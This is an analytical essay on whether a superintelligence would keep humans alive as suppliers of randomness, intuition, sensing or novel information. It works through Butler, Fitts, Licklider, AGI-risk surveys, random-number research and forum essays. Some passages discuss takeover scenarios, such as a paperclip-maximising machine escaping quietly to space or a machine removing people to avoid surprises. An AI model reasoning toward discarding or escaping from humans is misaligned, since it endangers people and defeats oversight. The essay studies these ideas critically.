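# Would advanced machines need humans? Proposals that people supply randomness, intuition or sensing to AI

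## What do these proposals claim, and where do they come from?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that machines far more capable than people would still keep people around, because people supply something the machines need and could not easily get elsewhere. This might be unpredictability, which computer programs seem to lack, intuition, meaning judgement whose steps a person cannot state, or contact with the physical world through eyes, hands and skin. Some writers extend the idea to animals and whole ecosystems.

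These proposals claim that people would have instrumental value to advanced machines, meaning that they would be useful for achieving the machines' goals. If they are right, even a machine with no concern for anybody would have a reason to protect its human suppliers. This differs from hoping that engineers will build machines that care about people for their own sake, or that laws will restrain machines that don't. Present-day machines obviously depend on people to build, power and repair them. The dispute is about superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task.

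Symbiosis is a lasting close association between two kinds of being. It may benefit both, or one at the other's expense, as with a tapeworm and its host. Complementarity means that a human and a machine together do better than either alone. Substitution means that a machine takes over a role that a human held. A translator and a program are complementary if the translator corrects the program's drafts and the result is better than either could manage separately. If the program improves until the corrections add nothing, and the publisher sends its drafts straight to print, the program has substituted for the translator. The two never had a symbiosis in any strong sense, because their association depended only on the current quality of the drafts.

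### The four premises

It is a long way from "people have something that machines lack" to "machines will keep people". Call the supposed contribution X. The argument then needs four premises:

1. Machines lack X.
2. X serves the machines' goals.
3. Humans are the cheapest source of X.
4. Getting X requires keeping humans alive and well.

An orchard owner who keeps bees for pollination shows how these fit together. Her crop depends on moving pollen between a hundred thousand blossoms, which she cannot do herself. Hives do it for less money than a crew with brushes, but only while the bees are alive. So she houses them and treats them for disease, whether or not she is fond of them.

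Any one of three changes would weaken the grower's reason to look after bees. If she replants with a variety that sets fruit without insects, the bees no longer serve any of her goals. If a company sells a pollinating drone that costs less than a hive, the bees are no longer the cheapest source of pollination. And if a neighbour rents out hives for the three weeks of blossom, she has no reason to care how those bees fare for the rest of the year.

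Since all four premises have to hold, moderate doubt about each adds up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 41 percent (0.8⁴). But defenders can propose more than one X, and only one has to work.

The premises also show which evidence matters. Whether a computer can produce its own random numbers bears on whether machines lack randomness. Whether fresh human writing improves an AI model bears on both whether machines lack something people have and whether it is useful to them. Trials comparing a machine working alone with a machine and a person working together test whether human intuition still adds anything. The price of sensors and robots, and what happens once machines can do every job, bear on whether people are the cheapest source of sensing. If a machine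 could get what it needed from a dish of living cells, or from people in wretched conditions, the premise about keeping humans alive and well would fail even if the other three held.

### Butler and the machines that could not breed

An early version of the argument appeared in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor that the English writer Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". A newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published it on 13 June 1863. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, with human choice in the role of natural selection. He expected this kingdom to produce humanity's successors, and people to become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people.

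Butler thought this might be quite comfortable. He reasoned that people generally treat their horses, cattle and sheep kindly because they depend on them, and that machines would depend on people in the same way. People would feed the machines, mend them when they were sick, make their dead bodies into new machines and, above all, deliver their young. He asked readers to imagine Britain cut off from foreign trade, with every animal in it dead except man. A terrible number of people would die, and he thought machines would be at least as badly off if mankind vanished.

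All four premises are there, with reproduction, feeding and repair as X. But Butler was unsure how long the arrangement could last. In one sentence he wrote that the breeding of machines would "remain always in our hands". A few lines later he wrote that machines depend on man "until" they develop reproductive organs of their own, and he conceded that they might well do so, since people had every interest in helping them. People were already using machines to make machines. That concession badly weakens the argument, because people would be working to end the machines' need for them, which is what protects them.

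Despite this comfortable conclusion, Butler closed his letter by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. The letter is so playful that it is hard to say how much of it he meant, and readers have taken it in opposite ways. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of ideas about AI risk lists it under 1863 as a warning that machine intelligence endangers humanity's existence.

Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, as he recalled in a preface to his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and the material went into the novel's chapters on machines. The case for a lasting human role is even weaker there. According to one passage, machines have only the "germ" of a reproductive system, but they had recently acquired the germs of a mouth and a stomach, and breeding could come next. By the same passage's reasoning, a machine need not copy itself directly to count as reproducing, because a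 butterfly reproduces by laying an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis.

### The Fitts list

By the middle of the twentieth century, engineers faced a practical form of Butler's question, which was how to divide a job between people and machines. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, an American body planning future air traffic control, paid for a study of the human role in it. Ten psychologists wrote the study, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) named six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day, and five in which machines appeared to surpass people. Engineers call this the Fitts list.

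| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
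| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The entries were supported by specific examples. On a dark night the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away. A driver can recognise her own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust, which no instrument of 1951 could do. Fitts and colleagues described judgement as drawing on experiences similar but not identical to the present case, which lets an experienced controller handle an emergency that differs from any he has met. In favour of machines, they cited an experiment in which pilots sat blindfolded and disoriented, then saw their instrument panel and had to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, and an automatic pilot would have been much quicker.

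Fitts and colleagues also rejected the idea that people should supervise machines and step in when they fail, a role people still like to reserve for themselves. They argued that people grow bored and inattentive at such work and sometimes fall asleep, so machines should generally monitor people.

The list gives little support for a permanent human role. It is evidence only about which abilities machines lacked in 1951, and it doesn't cover what would serve a machine's goals, since the goals all belonged to the people running the airways. Fitts and colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Several entries are now dated. For example, according to the report, nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, that is, draw general principles from masses of data. Machine learning, the method behind most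 current AI, does a version of this.

Fitts later came to think that making such a list had been a trap. He gave an argument in 1962 that applies well beyond air traffic control. If psychologists understood how a person performs some function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a device that performs the function as well or better. Failure to build the device therefore shows only that the psychology is incomplete. A defender of a special human contribution can answer that some abilities may be impossible to model this way, but this has to be argued for each ability, and a list of things machines cannot yet do is not enough to establish it.

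### Licklider's interim partnership

The word "symbiosis" entered the discussion from biology. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree and the small insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which depends on the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds inside the fig's ovary. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, hoped human brains and computers would be coupled about as tightly.

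Licklider's evidence came from his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he set aside for technical work, and he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. Licklider acknowledged that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour.

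In Licklider's proposal, people would set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years". They would ask the questions, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also step in when something very improbable happened or the program had no routine for the case. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do other clerical work between decisions. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role.

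In Licklider's scheme, the person gets most of the benefit. The computer helps the person think faster and better, but it has no aims of its own for the person to advance. The two complement each other in the service of human goals, whereas the fig and the insect each need the other for their own purposes.

Licklider also distinguished symbiotic systems from "semi-automatic" ones, which were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. He put some large control systems of his time in the second group, because their human operators remained mainly to perform functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate. This distinction counts against many later proposals. A system that used people to read gauges or supply random numbers, only because nobody had yet automated those tasks, would fit his description of semi-automatic well.

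Licklider, who wrote the most famous statement of human-computer symbiosis, did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it was probably not "the ultimate paradigm", and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone. Before then, he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider took this to leave about five years for developing the partnership and 15 for using it, but added that the 15 might turn out to be 10 or 500.

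### "They Will Need Us"

Half a century later, researchers concerned about AI risk looked for the strong form of the argument. In a draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser set out to survey every major proposal for dealing with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that perform at or above the human level in many domains. They opened the draft to public comment for a week, then withdrew it for revision.

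While the survey was being written, it had a category called "They Will Need Us" for claims that AI poses no great risk because it will always need something that humans have. The category held only two sources, Butler's letter and a 1961 paper by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that human minds can do something in mathematics that no machine can. Lucas is an awkward fit because his argument, even if sound, supports only the premise that machines lack something, and a machine might not need the ability he had in mind.

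The survey's team suspected that they had heard the claim from more than two sources, so they asked readers for further examples, from blog posts as well as academic papers. They wanted arguments that a machine would lose something essentially irreplaceable by destroying humanity, and they excluded arguments that machines would profit from trading with people. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at making everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage, so an argument from trade does not require people to have something that machines lack.

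People who replied suggested other ways machines might need humans. One cited a remark by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge that people could serve as a backup, since they would rebuild a technological civilisation if all the machines disappeared. Another suggested that a superintelligence would study its own origins closely to guess what kinds of alien it might meet, and would preserve human history for that purpose. Both ideas name a goal that people would serve, but they give weaker support to the premise about keeping humans alive and well. Very good records might be enough for studying history, and a backup needs only enough survivors to start again. Several readers were unimpressed by all proposals of this kind, and one pointed out that a machine needing people does not guarantee a good outcome for them.

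The published version is Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. The claim would naturally belong in the part on "do nothing" responses, but the three positions with headings there are that AI is too distant to be worth attention, that it poses little risk, and that human extinction would not matter. The next part, on integrating machines with society, has no "They Will Need Us" heading either, though it does include the argument from trade. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this argument assumes machines would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner.

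Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a view close to the missing category, held by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. He thinks a single computer is extremely unlikely to outdo the distributed intelligence of many minds, and that superintelligence will come from improving a "global brain" made up of everyone on Earth, so people would be parts of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that many copies of an AGI could also form a community of minds, and might come to make up most of the global brain.

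The category is nearly empty, which suggests that few people had worked the idea out step by step and that readers will often have to supply the missing premises themselves. The lack of examples does not refute the idea.

### Three contributions, and how long a need lasts

One proposal is that machines would value people as a source of randomness. Engineers used to consider human unpredictability a nuisance. Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", and a reviewer quoted in the foreword to the report by Fitts and colleagues warned designers that a person's output is not always simply a function of the input.

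The claim about intuition is older, since improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement were all on the human side of the Fitts list. Its advocates sometimes speak of "non-linear" thought, by which they usually mean reaching a conclusion without working through the steps. Sensing was also on the list, in the entries on detecting faint signals and perceiving patterns. The supposed human contribution here is a body with eyes, ears and hands already out in the world.

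For each of these, a temporary need is much easier to defend than a permanent one. But a temporary need protects people only until a substitute arrives, and it gives the machine or its owners a reason to speed up the substitute, particularly if human help is slow or expensive. It can still be valuable, because it gives people time to prepare and some bargaining power in the meantime. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a modern form of Butler's point about breeding when they say that as long as machines need humans to produce better computer hardware, that need limits how fast the machines can improve themselves. They add that factories may already be automated enough by the time AGI exists.

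The end of a temporary need can also come faster than its early stages suggest. Suppose people do a share *h* of some development work and machines do the rest in almost no time. The work can then go at most 1/*h* times as fast as when people did all of it. Cutting the human share from all to half doubles the speed. Cutting it from half to one hundredth raises the limit from 2 to 100, a further fiftyfold gain. Sotala and Yampolskiy make the same point, though they put this last gain at ninety-nine times, which seems to be a slip. They warn that the slow early phase might give a false impression of safety.

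A permanent need for humans would have to rest on something engineering could not remove, such as a theorem, a law of physics or a permanent cost advantage. Evidence that people help today's machines cannot establish such a need. For randomness, at least, there is a well-developed theory to consult.

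## Do machines need people as a source of random numbers?

The theory starts from the fact that a computer program follows fixed rules, so it gives the same output whenever it starts from the same state with the same input. Any real unpredictability has to come from outside the program. A person at a keyboard is one outside source, and some widely used programs have asked their users for randomness.

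### What computers do with randomness

Cryptography has the strictest requirements for random numbers. An encryption key is a number that an attacker must not be able to guess. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except its key. Halprin and Naor point out in *Games for Extracting Randomness* that if a deterministic calculation produced the key, the attacker could run the same calculation and get the same key.

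Randomness is also useful outside cryptography. A program can estimate a country's average income from a few thousand households picked at random, without reading every tax return. A program looking for a short delivery route can start from many random routes, so it doesn't spend all its time improving a bad one.

Random numbers are also useful in games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a habit loses to an opponent who spots it, so the best plan is to choose each side half the time, at random. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and an advanced machine with rivals would sometimes benefit from using one.

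It is easy to accept that randomness serves machines' goals. Sampling and search mostly need numbers free of patterns that would distort the result, and it usually does no harm if somebody could have predicted them. Cryptographic keys and mixed strategies need numbers that an opponent cannot predict.

### Pseudorandom, hardware and quantum generators

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a very long sequence. With a good generator, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the sequence from coin tosses without the seed. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the whole sequence.

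Min-entropy measures unpredictability. The *min-entropy* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the formula as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely outcome. A fair coin has one bit of min-entropy. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.415 bits, because an attacker who always guesses heads will be right 75 percent of the time. An attacker's best single guess at a string with *k* bits of min-entropy succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

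A million bits stretched from a 256-bit seed have at most 256 bits of min-entropy, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds. This is enough in practice, since nobody can try that many seeds, but the seed itself has to come from a source outside the generator.

A hardware generator produces random numbers by measuring a noisy physical process, for example in an electrical circuit. Intel's *Digital Random Number Generator Software Implementation Guide* describes one built into the company's processors, with one instruction that supplies random numbers for keys and another that supplies seeds for software generators. Intel commissioned the firm Cryptography Research to review an early version, so the review isn't fully independent. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator*, the reviewers thought the design very conservative and found no problem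 that materially affected its security. NIST's recommendation on such sources, by Sonmez, Barker and colleagues (2018), describes them as intended for use with a deterministic generator, which expands their output into a longer stream of numbers.

A quantum generator is a hardware generator that measures a quantum process, such as a particle of light either passing through a half-silvered mirror or bouncing off it. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determines the outcome beforehand.

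A computer can easily include a noisy circuit that produces random numbers, so people who think machines must be deterministic are right only about software.

### When people really were the source

The encryption program PGP asked users to type or move the mouse at random before it made an encryption key. Linux and Windows gathered randomness in the background from details of how people used the mouse, keyboard and hard disk. Typists choose which letter to press but have very little control over the exact millisecond they press it.

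Halprin and Naor criticized both methods. Casual users tend to make much the same movements every time a program prompts them. Background activity stops when nobody is using the machine, and an attacker can make it predictable by persuading a user to do certain tasks. *Creating Randomness with Games* adds that running short of randomness is a practical problem on servers, which may have no input devices. It proposes games as a remedy, but a processor with its own random number generator removes the shortage without them.

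Some of the worst failures of random number generators had little to do with the supply of randomness. A bug in the generator of Debian, a version of Linux, made many cryptographic keys highly predictable. The fault was in the code, so more randomness from people's typing would not have fixed it, and nobody discovered it for about two years, until May 2008.

### How badly people imitate chance

When psychologists ask people for a number, the usual answer is 7 if the range is 1 to 10 and 17 if it is 1 to 20. Halprin and Naor cite a 2008 study by Figurska and colleagues in which people made up strings of digits. The participants repeated a digit 7.58 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent expected by chance, and moved to a neighbouring digit more than 32 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent.

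People who try to invent a random sequence from two options, such as heads and tails, typically alternate too much. Each toss of a fair coin differs from the one before half the time, so runs of four or five heads are common in a long series. People make the same mistake when they judge randomness, and they rated sequences invented by other people as more random than real coin tosses. *The Perception of Randomness*, a 1991 article by Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar, collects findings of this kind.

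People choose more randomly when they compete. In 1992 Rapoport and Budescu had people play matching pennies with red and black cards, and their choices were much closer to random than when they simply tried to imitate a random process. Players have a reason to avoid patterns, because an opponent can exploit them. Some patterns remain, however. In a later experiment by Eliaz and Rubinstein, the player trying to match the other's choice won up to 54.2 percent of rounds, compared with the 50 percent expected from random play, and players who had just won by matching repeated their choice 60.7 percent of the time.

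Halprin and Naor built a generator on this idea. In their online game, the player hides mice on a field of slightly more than 512 by 256 points, and the computer drops an elephant somewhere on it. The number of mice goes up by one each round, and the game ends when the elephant lands on one. The computer usually aims the elephant at places the player has used recently, so players who repeat themselves tend to lose sooner. After 482 people had clicked 24,008 times, the most popular point had only seven clicks. But people tended to put each mouse close to the last one. Allowing for this, Halprin and Naor estimated about 9.9 bits of min-entropy per click.

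Halprin and Naor concluded that a person could produce a nearly perfect 128-bit key in under two minutes. The estimate is optimistic, since it pools the clicks of many people and assumes that each click depends only on the one before. They acknowledge that this was not a rigorous scientific experiment, but it shows that people can seed a random number generator if they have to.

### Language models also pick 7

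Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have similar habits. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. When asked for a random whole number, the aligned models gave 7 far more often than any other. The base models' answers weren't random either, but the aligned models did roughly ten times worse, or more, on a standard measure of unevenness. All the models gave a more even spread of numbers when asked for ten in a row, but this is weak evidence of randomness, because a sequence that avoids repeats can be evenly spread and still be easy to predict.

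Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked 47 and 57 most often, followed by 42 and 73. Raising the "temperature", which evens out a model's probabilities, did not remove this preference. The model is now old, but the problem persists. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, both creates and strengthens such preferences. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses them to estimate a model's bias when it grades something. It prompts the model for random whole numbers in many different wordings and takes the numbers it favours as the estimate.

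AI does not need people to supply randomness, because the computer running the model already has a good random number generator. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or number, and a separate routine uses pseudorandom numbers to draw one of them. If the model gives 7 a probability of 60 percent, a correctly working routine returns 7 about 60 percent of the time. A model that can run code can avoid this bias by calling the computer's generator directly. Asking a person would not remove the bias, because people also favour 7.

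### How fast can people make random bits?

Suppose a person taps out heads and tails and alternates 60 percent of the time, with no other habit. An attacker does best by always guessing that the next press will differ from the last, and is right with probability 0.6. The min-entropy is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.737 bits per press. A 256-bit key then takes 256 / 0.737, or about 347 presses, which is about 174 seconds at two presses a second.

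The raw presses are not random enough to make a good key. NIST counts a string as fully random only if its min-entropy per bit is within 2⁻³² of one bit, or about one part in four billion, a standard that Buller, Kaufer and colleagues (2023) justify. Our tapper falls short by about a quarter of a bit. A randomness extractor can fix this by condensing a long, biased string into a shorter, nearly uniform one. With the simplest extractor that Halprin and Naor describe, a string with *k* bits of min-entropy gives *k* − 2 log₂(1/ε) output bits, where ε is the permitted distance from perfect randomness. For ε = 2⁻⁶⁴ the loss is 128 bits, so the tapper needs 384 bits of min-entropy to make the key, which takes about 260 seconds.

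If all eight billion people on Earth tapped at this speed, they would produce about 12 gigabits of min-entropy a second (8 billion × 2 × 0.737). *On-Chip Quantum Randomness Amplification* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a light-based chip, 11 millimetres square and 3 millimetres thick, that produces 20 million nearly perfect random bits a second. About 590 of these chips would match that rate. The chips would fit in a coffee mug, but the lasers and measuring equipment around them would not.

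The chip improves weakly random bits, so it needs a supply of them. In Li and colleagues' example, it turns 100 billion biased bits into 1.8 billion good ones, a ratio of about 56 to 1. Running one chip at full speed requires about 1.1 billion biased bits a second from another source. Our tapper's bits would be good enough, because the chip can handle input much more biased than a 60 percent tendency to alternate. But supplying one chip would take more than 500 million people tapping without a break.

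| Source | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| One person tapping twice a second | 1.5 bits a second |
| Everyone on Earth tapping twice a second | 12 billion bits a second |
| NIST's public randomness beacon | 8.5 bits a second |
| Light-based chip, after improving its input | 20 million bits a second |
| Trapped-ion quantum computer, certified bits (2025) | 1 bit a second |

In the last row, one person generates random numbers faster than a quantum computer, but the quantum experiment was designed to solve a much harder problem.

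### Proving that bits are random

Random bits bought over the internet can pass every statistical test even if the seller prepared them last year and kept a copy. *Tight Query Lower Bounds for Quantum Sampling* (2026) notes that making random bits with quantum mechanics is straightforward, but convincing a user who doesn't trust the hardware is much harder.

Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, tackled this with a 56-qubit quantum computer made by Quantinuum. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. The customer sends the machine randomly generated circuits, which are lists of quantum operations. For each circuit, the machine must return a 56-bit string drawn from the probabilities that the circuit defines, in about 2.2 seconds on average. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100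 seconds to simulate each circuit, so someone faking the answers with ordinary computers could not keep up.

The customer then checks a sample of the answers, with no time limit. In the experiment, supercomputers checked 1,522 of the 30,010 answers, using a score that averages about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and about 0 for strings unrelated to the circuits. The machine scored 0.32, just above the pass mark of 0.3. The team therefore certified 71,313 bits of min-entropy against a cheater with four times the power of the Frontier supercomputer. After extraction, the rate was about one bit a second.

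The guarantee covers only certain cheating strategies, and Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues say that the low rate and their many assumptions limit its immediate use. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) criticises the data from an earlier Quantinuum experiment with random circuits. It argues that taking few samples from each of many circuits makes it hard to detect whether somebody has tuned the results, and that this is a particular concern for certified randomness.

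Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) later improved the method in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*. They waited until the last moment to send the final instruction, which sets what the machine must measure. This cut the time available for cheating to about 30 milliseconds. Their version can also start from weak randomness, whereas the earlier one needed perfect randomness.

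Trust is probably the best practical argument for a human source. According to *Creating Randomness with Games*, many engineers lost faith in hardware generators after Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency. An advanced machine might suspect that whoever built its chips had tampered with the generator. A person typing would at least be a separate source.

This has some merit, because combining independent sources improves security. But the sources need not be human. Halprin and Naor list clouds, atmospheric noise and lava lamps among the sources engineers have used, and a machine could combine several of these. People are also not especially trustworthy sources, because an attacker can watch them, learn their habits or ask them to press certain keys, and their bits come with no certificate of randomness.

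### The Big Bell Test

Physicists have wanted human choices for a different reason, which was to test local realism. This is the view that physical things have their properties whether or not anyone observes them, and that no influence travels faster than light. In a Bell test, two stations each receive one of a pair of entangled particles, which share a quantum state. Each station picks one of several measurements and records the result. The physicist John Bell proved that local realism limits how strongly the two sets of results can be correlated. In a common version of the test, a score called *S* cannot exceed 2 under local realism, but quantum mechanics predicts that it can.

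Bell's proof assumes that the choice of measurement is independent of any hidden properties of the particles. If a physical device makes the choice, a sceptic can object that some earlier event influenced both the device and the particles. Physicists call this the freedom-of-choice loophole. *Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018) describes a circular problem, in which a Bell test needs random choices but nobody can certify randomness unconditionally without a Bell test. Bell suggested that experimenters could use their free will to make the choices, but this was impractical in the 1970s because people are so slow.

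Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, avoided this problem by recruiting about 100,000 people to play an online game that rewarded them for entering zeros and ones that a simple learning program failed to predict. The players produced 97,347,490 choices, and on 30 November 2016 they sustained more than 1,000 bits a second for 12 hours. The choices were sent to 12 laboratories on five continents, which ran 13 experiments.

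As usual, the players' choices were not very random. They entered 0 about 52.4 percent of the time and alternated about 64 percent of the time. The experiments could still use these choices, which had to be independent of the particles but could follow a pattern. Most of the experiments strongly contradicted local realism.

Some of the laboratories also compared human choices with machine-made ones. In Vienna, *S* was 2.639 ± 0.008 with human choices and 2.643 ± 0.006 with choices from a quantum generator. In Munich, the figures were 2.427 and 2.413, each with an uncertainty of about 0.022. The human choices made no detectable difference to the results.

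Using human choices added a different assumption, that human will is free. Abellán and colleagues conclude that if it is, some physical events are intrinsically random. This result is interesting for people who are surer of their own freedom than of any physical device. But anyone who thinks the brain is a physical system has little reason to exempt it from the sceptic's objection, since an earlier event could have influenced the brain too. If everything, including human choices, was fixed at the beginning of the universe, no experiment can show it.

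Human choices are also too slow for these tests to rule out a signal passing from a choice at one station to the measurement at the other, since light could cross the diameter of the Earth in 43 milliseconds. The team tried to compensate by using the same human bits in many different experiments at once. Other physicists have proposed taking the choices from light that left distant cosmic sources billions of years ago. Any hidden influence linking the choices to the measurement results would then have to date back billions of years, and the method needs no human choices.

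### Which premise fails

Machines can generate their own randomness. A program can't do so by itself, but any computer with a noisy circuit can, and ordinary processors already include one. People are also far from the cheapest source of random numbers.

A defender could imagine a machine that relies on no physical device and accepts random bits only from people. Even then, its need for people would do little to protect them. One person can tap out a seed in under five minutes, and a pseudorandom generator can stretch it into as many numbers as the machine is ever likely to use. If the seed leaked, someone could tap out another just as quickly. A handful of people would be more than enough, and the machine would not have to keep them well. Human writing is a stronger candidate for something machines need, because it carries information about the world, which random bits do not.

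## Do machines need people as a source of new information?

Today's language models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Some writers conclude that even a superintelligence would want to keep people, because it could still learn from them after reading every book they had written.

### Humanity as a deposit of complexity

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, sets out all the steps. Its author called it speculative and asked readers for criticism. The argument runs as follows:

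1. More intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligence would try to become more intelligent whatever else it wanted.
2. Intelligence is a matter of compression, meaning the discovery of patterns that describe the world more briefly.
3. A machine that runs a simulation only works out the consequences of patterns it already has, so new patterns must come from outside.
4. Space is mostly empty, and stars and gas planets are simple. Life on Earth and human civilisation are the largest known deposit of complexity.
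5. A superintelligence would therefore preserve humanity, once it was sure that people could not threaten its survival.

The essay's example is a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. It might one day meet a rival from elsewhere whose goal is to fill the universe with screwdrivers. Some pattern in human life might help it win, but it cannot predict which one, so destroying people would destroy its own training data. It would also disturb people as little as possible, because interference would spoil the data. In the essay's scenario, the machine leaves for space so quietly that people might never learn it had escaped.

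This argument is unusual in covering all four premises, including the one about keeping people well. The third and fourth are doubtful. Even if both hold, the deposit includes every living thing on Earth, so a machine could preserve the rainforests but not people.

### People as data that nobody can compress

*AI Needs Us?*, another essay on the forum, assumes that a superintelligence will already have achieved most of its practical goals, so its main remaining aim will be to learn. It then claims that no model of humanity can replace humanity, just as no map can replace a city.

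One reason the essay gives is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. If the shortest program for a person's life is as long as the life itself, no machine can reduce that person to a formula. The essay also points out that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn how they turn out is to let them run. Tiny differences can also have large effects. According to a calculation the essay cites, predicting the ninth collision on a pool table requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe.

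The essayist anticipated the objection that a rough model of people would be good enough, and replied that such a model might work until a small invention or cultural shift made its forecasts wrong. But a machine needs to forecast human society only while that society exists. If people disappeared, so would the surprises they cause, and a machine that simply aimed to avoid surprises might treat this as a reason to get rid of people.

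People aren't the only unpredictable things either, since the pool table is unpredictable too. A machine can also copy data that it cannot compress. A full recording of someone's conversations may take up a lot of storage, but a machine that has it no longer needs the speaker to supply that information. So complexity gives a machine, at most, a reason to keep watching what people do.

### Curious machines

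In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber presents a theory of what makes data interesting. He measures the "beauty" of an observation by how few bits an observer needs to encode it, given what the observer already knows. Its interestingness is the rate at which that number falls as the observer learns. Suppose a table of planetary positions takes 10,000 bits to store, and an astronomer finds a law that cuts this to 2,000. She has made 8,000 bits of progress, but she can make no more from the same table once she has learned the law. Schmidhuber proposes building machines that get a reward for each bit they save.

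In an interview with The Hindu (2017), he said machines like this would be "super interested" in people until the machines understood life and civilisation. Later they would be much more interested in one another, and would move out into space, where there is far more sunlight. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that machines would lose interest in life once they understood it. This follows from his theory, in which interest ends when learning does. He gave The Hindu a different reason to expect people to survive. People are much smarter than frogs, he said, and there are still lots of frogs. He granted that people have wiped out many other species by accident.

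Elon Musk used a simpler version of this argument when he launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. He wanted to build a "maximally curious" AI (Fortune, 2023) because, according to a transcript of the talk on Readwise, "to super-intelligence humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said he was a huge fan of Mars but found it much less interesting than Earth with people on it. That April, he had told Fox News that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate people, because they are an interesting part of it (Silicon Republic, 2023).

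Musk compared Earth with bare planets, and Earth is easily more interesting than those. A commenter on *Some quotes & few personal opinions*, a forum post about xAI's plan, thought a curious machine might be more interested in covering the Earth with machines like itself.

### What Kolmogorov complexity leaves out

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is K(*x*) = min{|*p*| : U(*p*) = *x*}, the length of the shortest program *p* that makes the computer U output *x*. A string of a million ones has a very low K, because a short loop can print it. A million coin tosses almost never have a description much shorter than the list of results, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The chance that a string of fair tosses has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself is below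 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Pure noise therefore has the highest Kolmogorov complexity. Television static has more of it per bit than Shakespeare's writing, and a machine that needed complexity in this sense could get it from a noisy circuit.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, illustrate the problem with a cup of coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top and again when it has mixed in completely, although the particles' positions are then as disordered as they can be. The cup is most interesting in between, when tendrils of cream run through the coffee. A good measure of how interesting a state is should be low both before mixing and after it, but Kolmogorov complexity (K) keeps rising with disorder.

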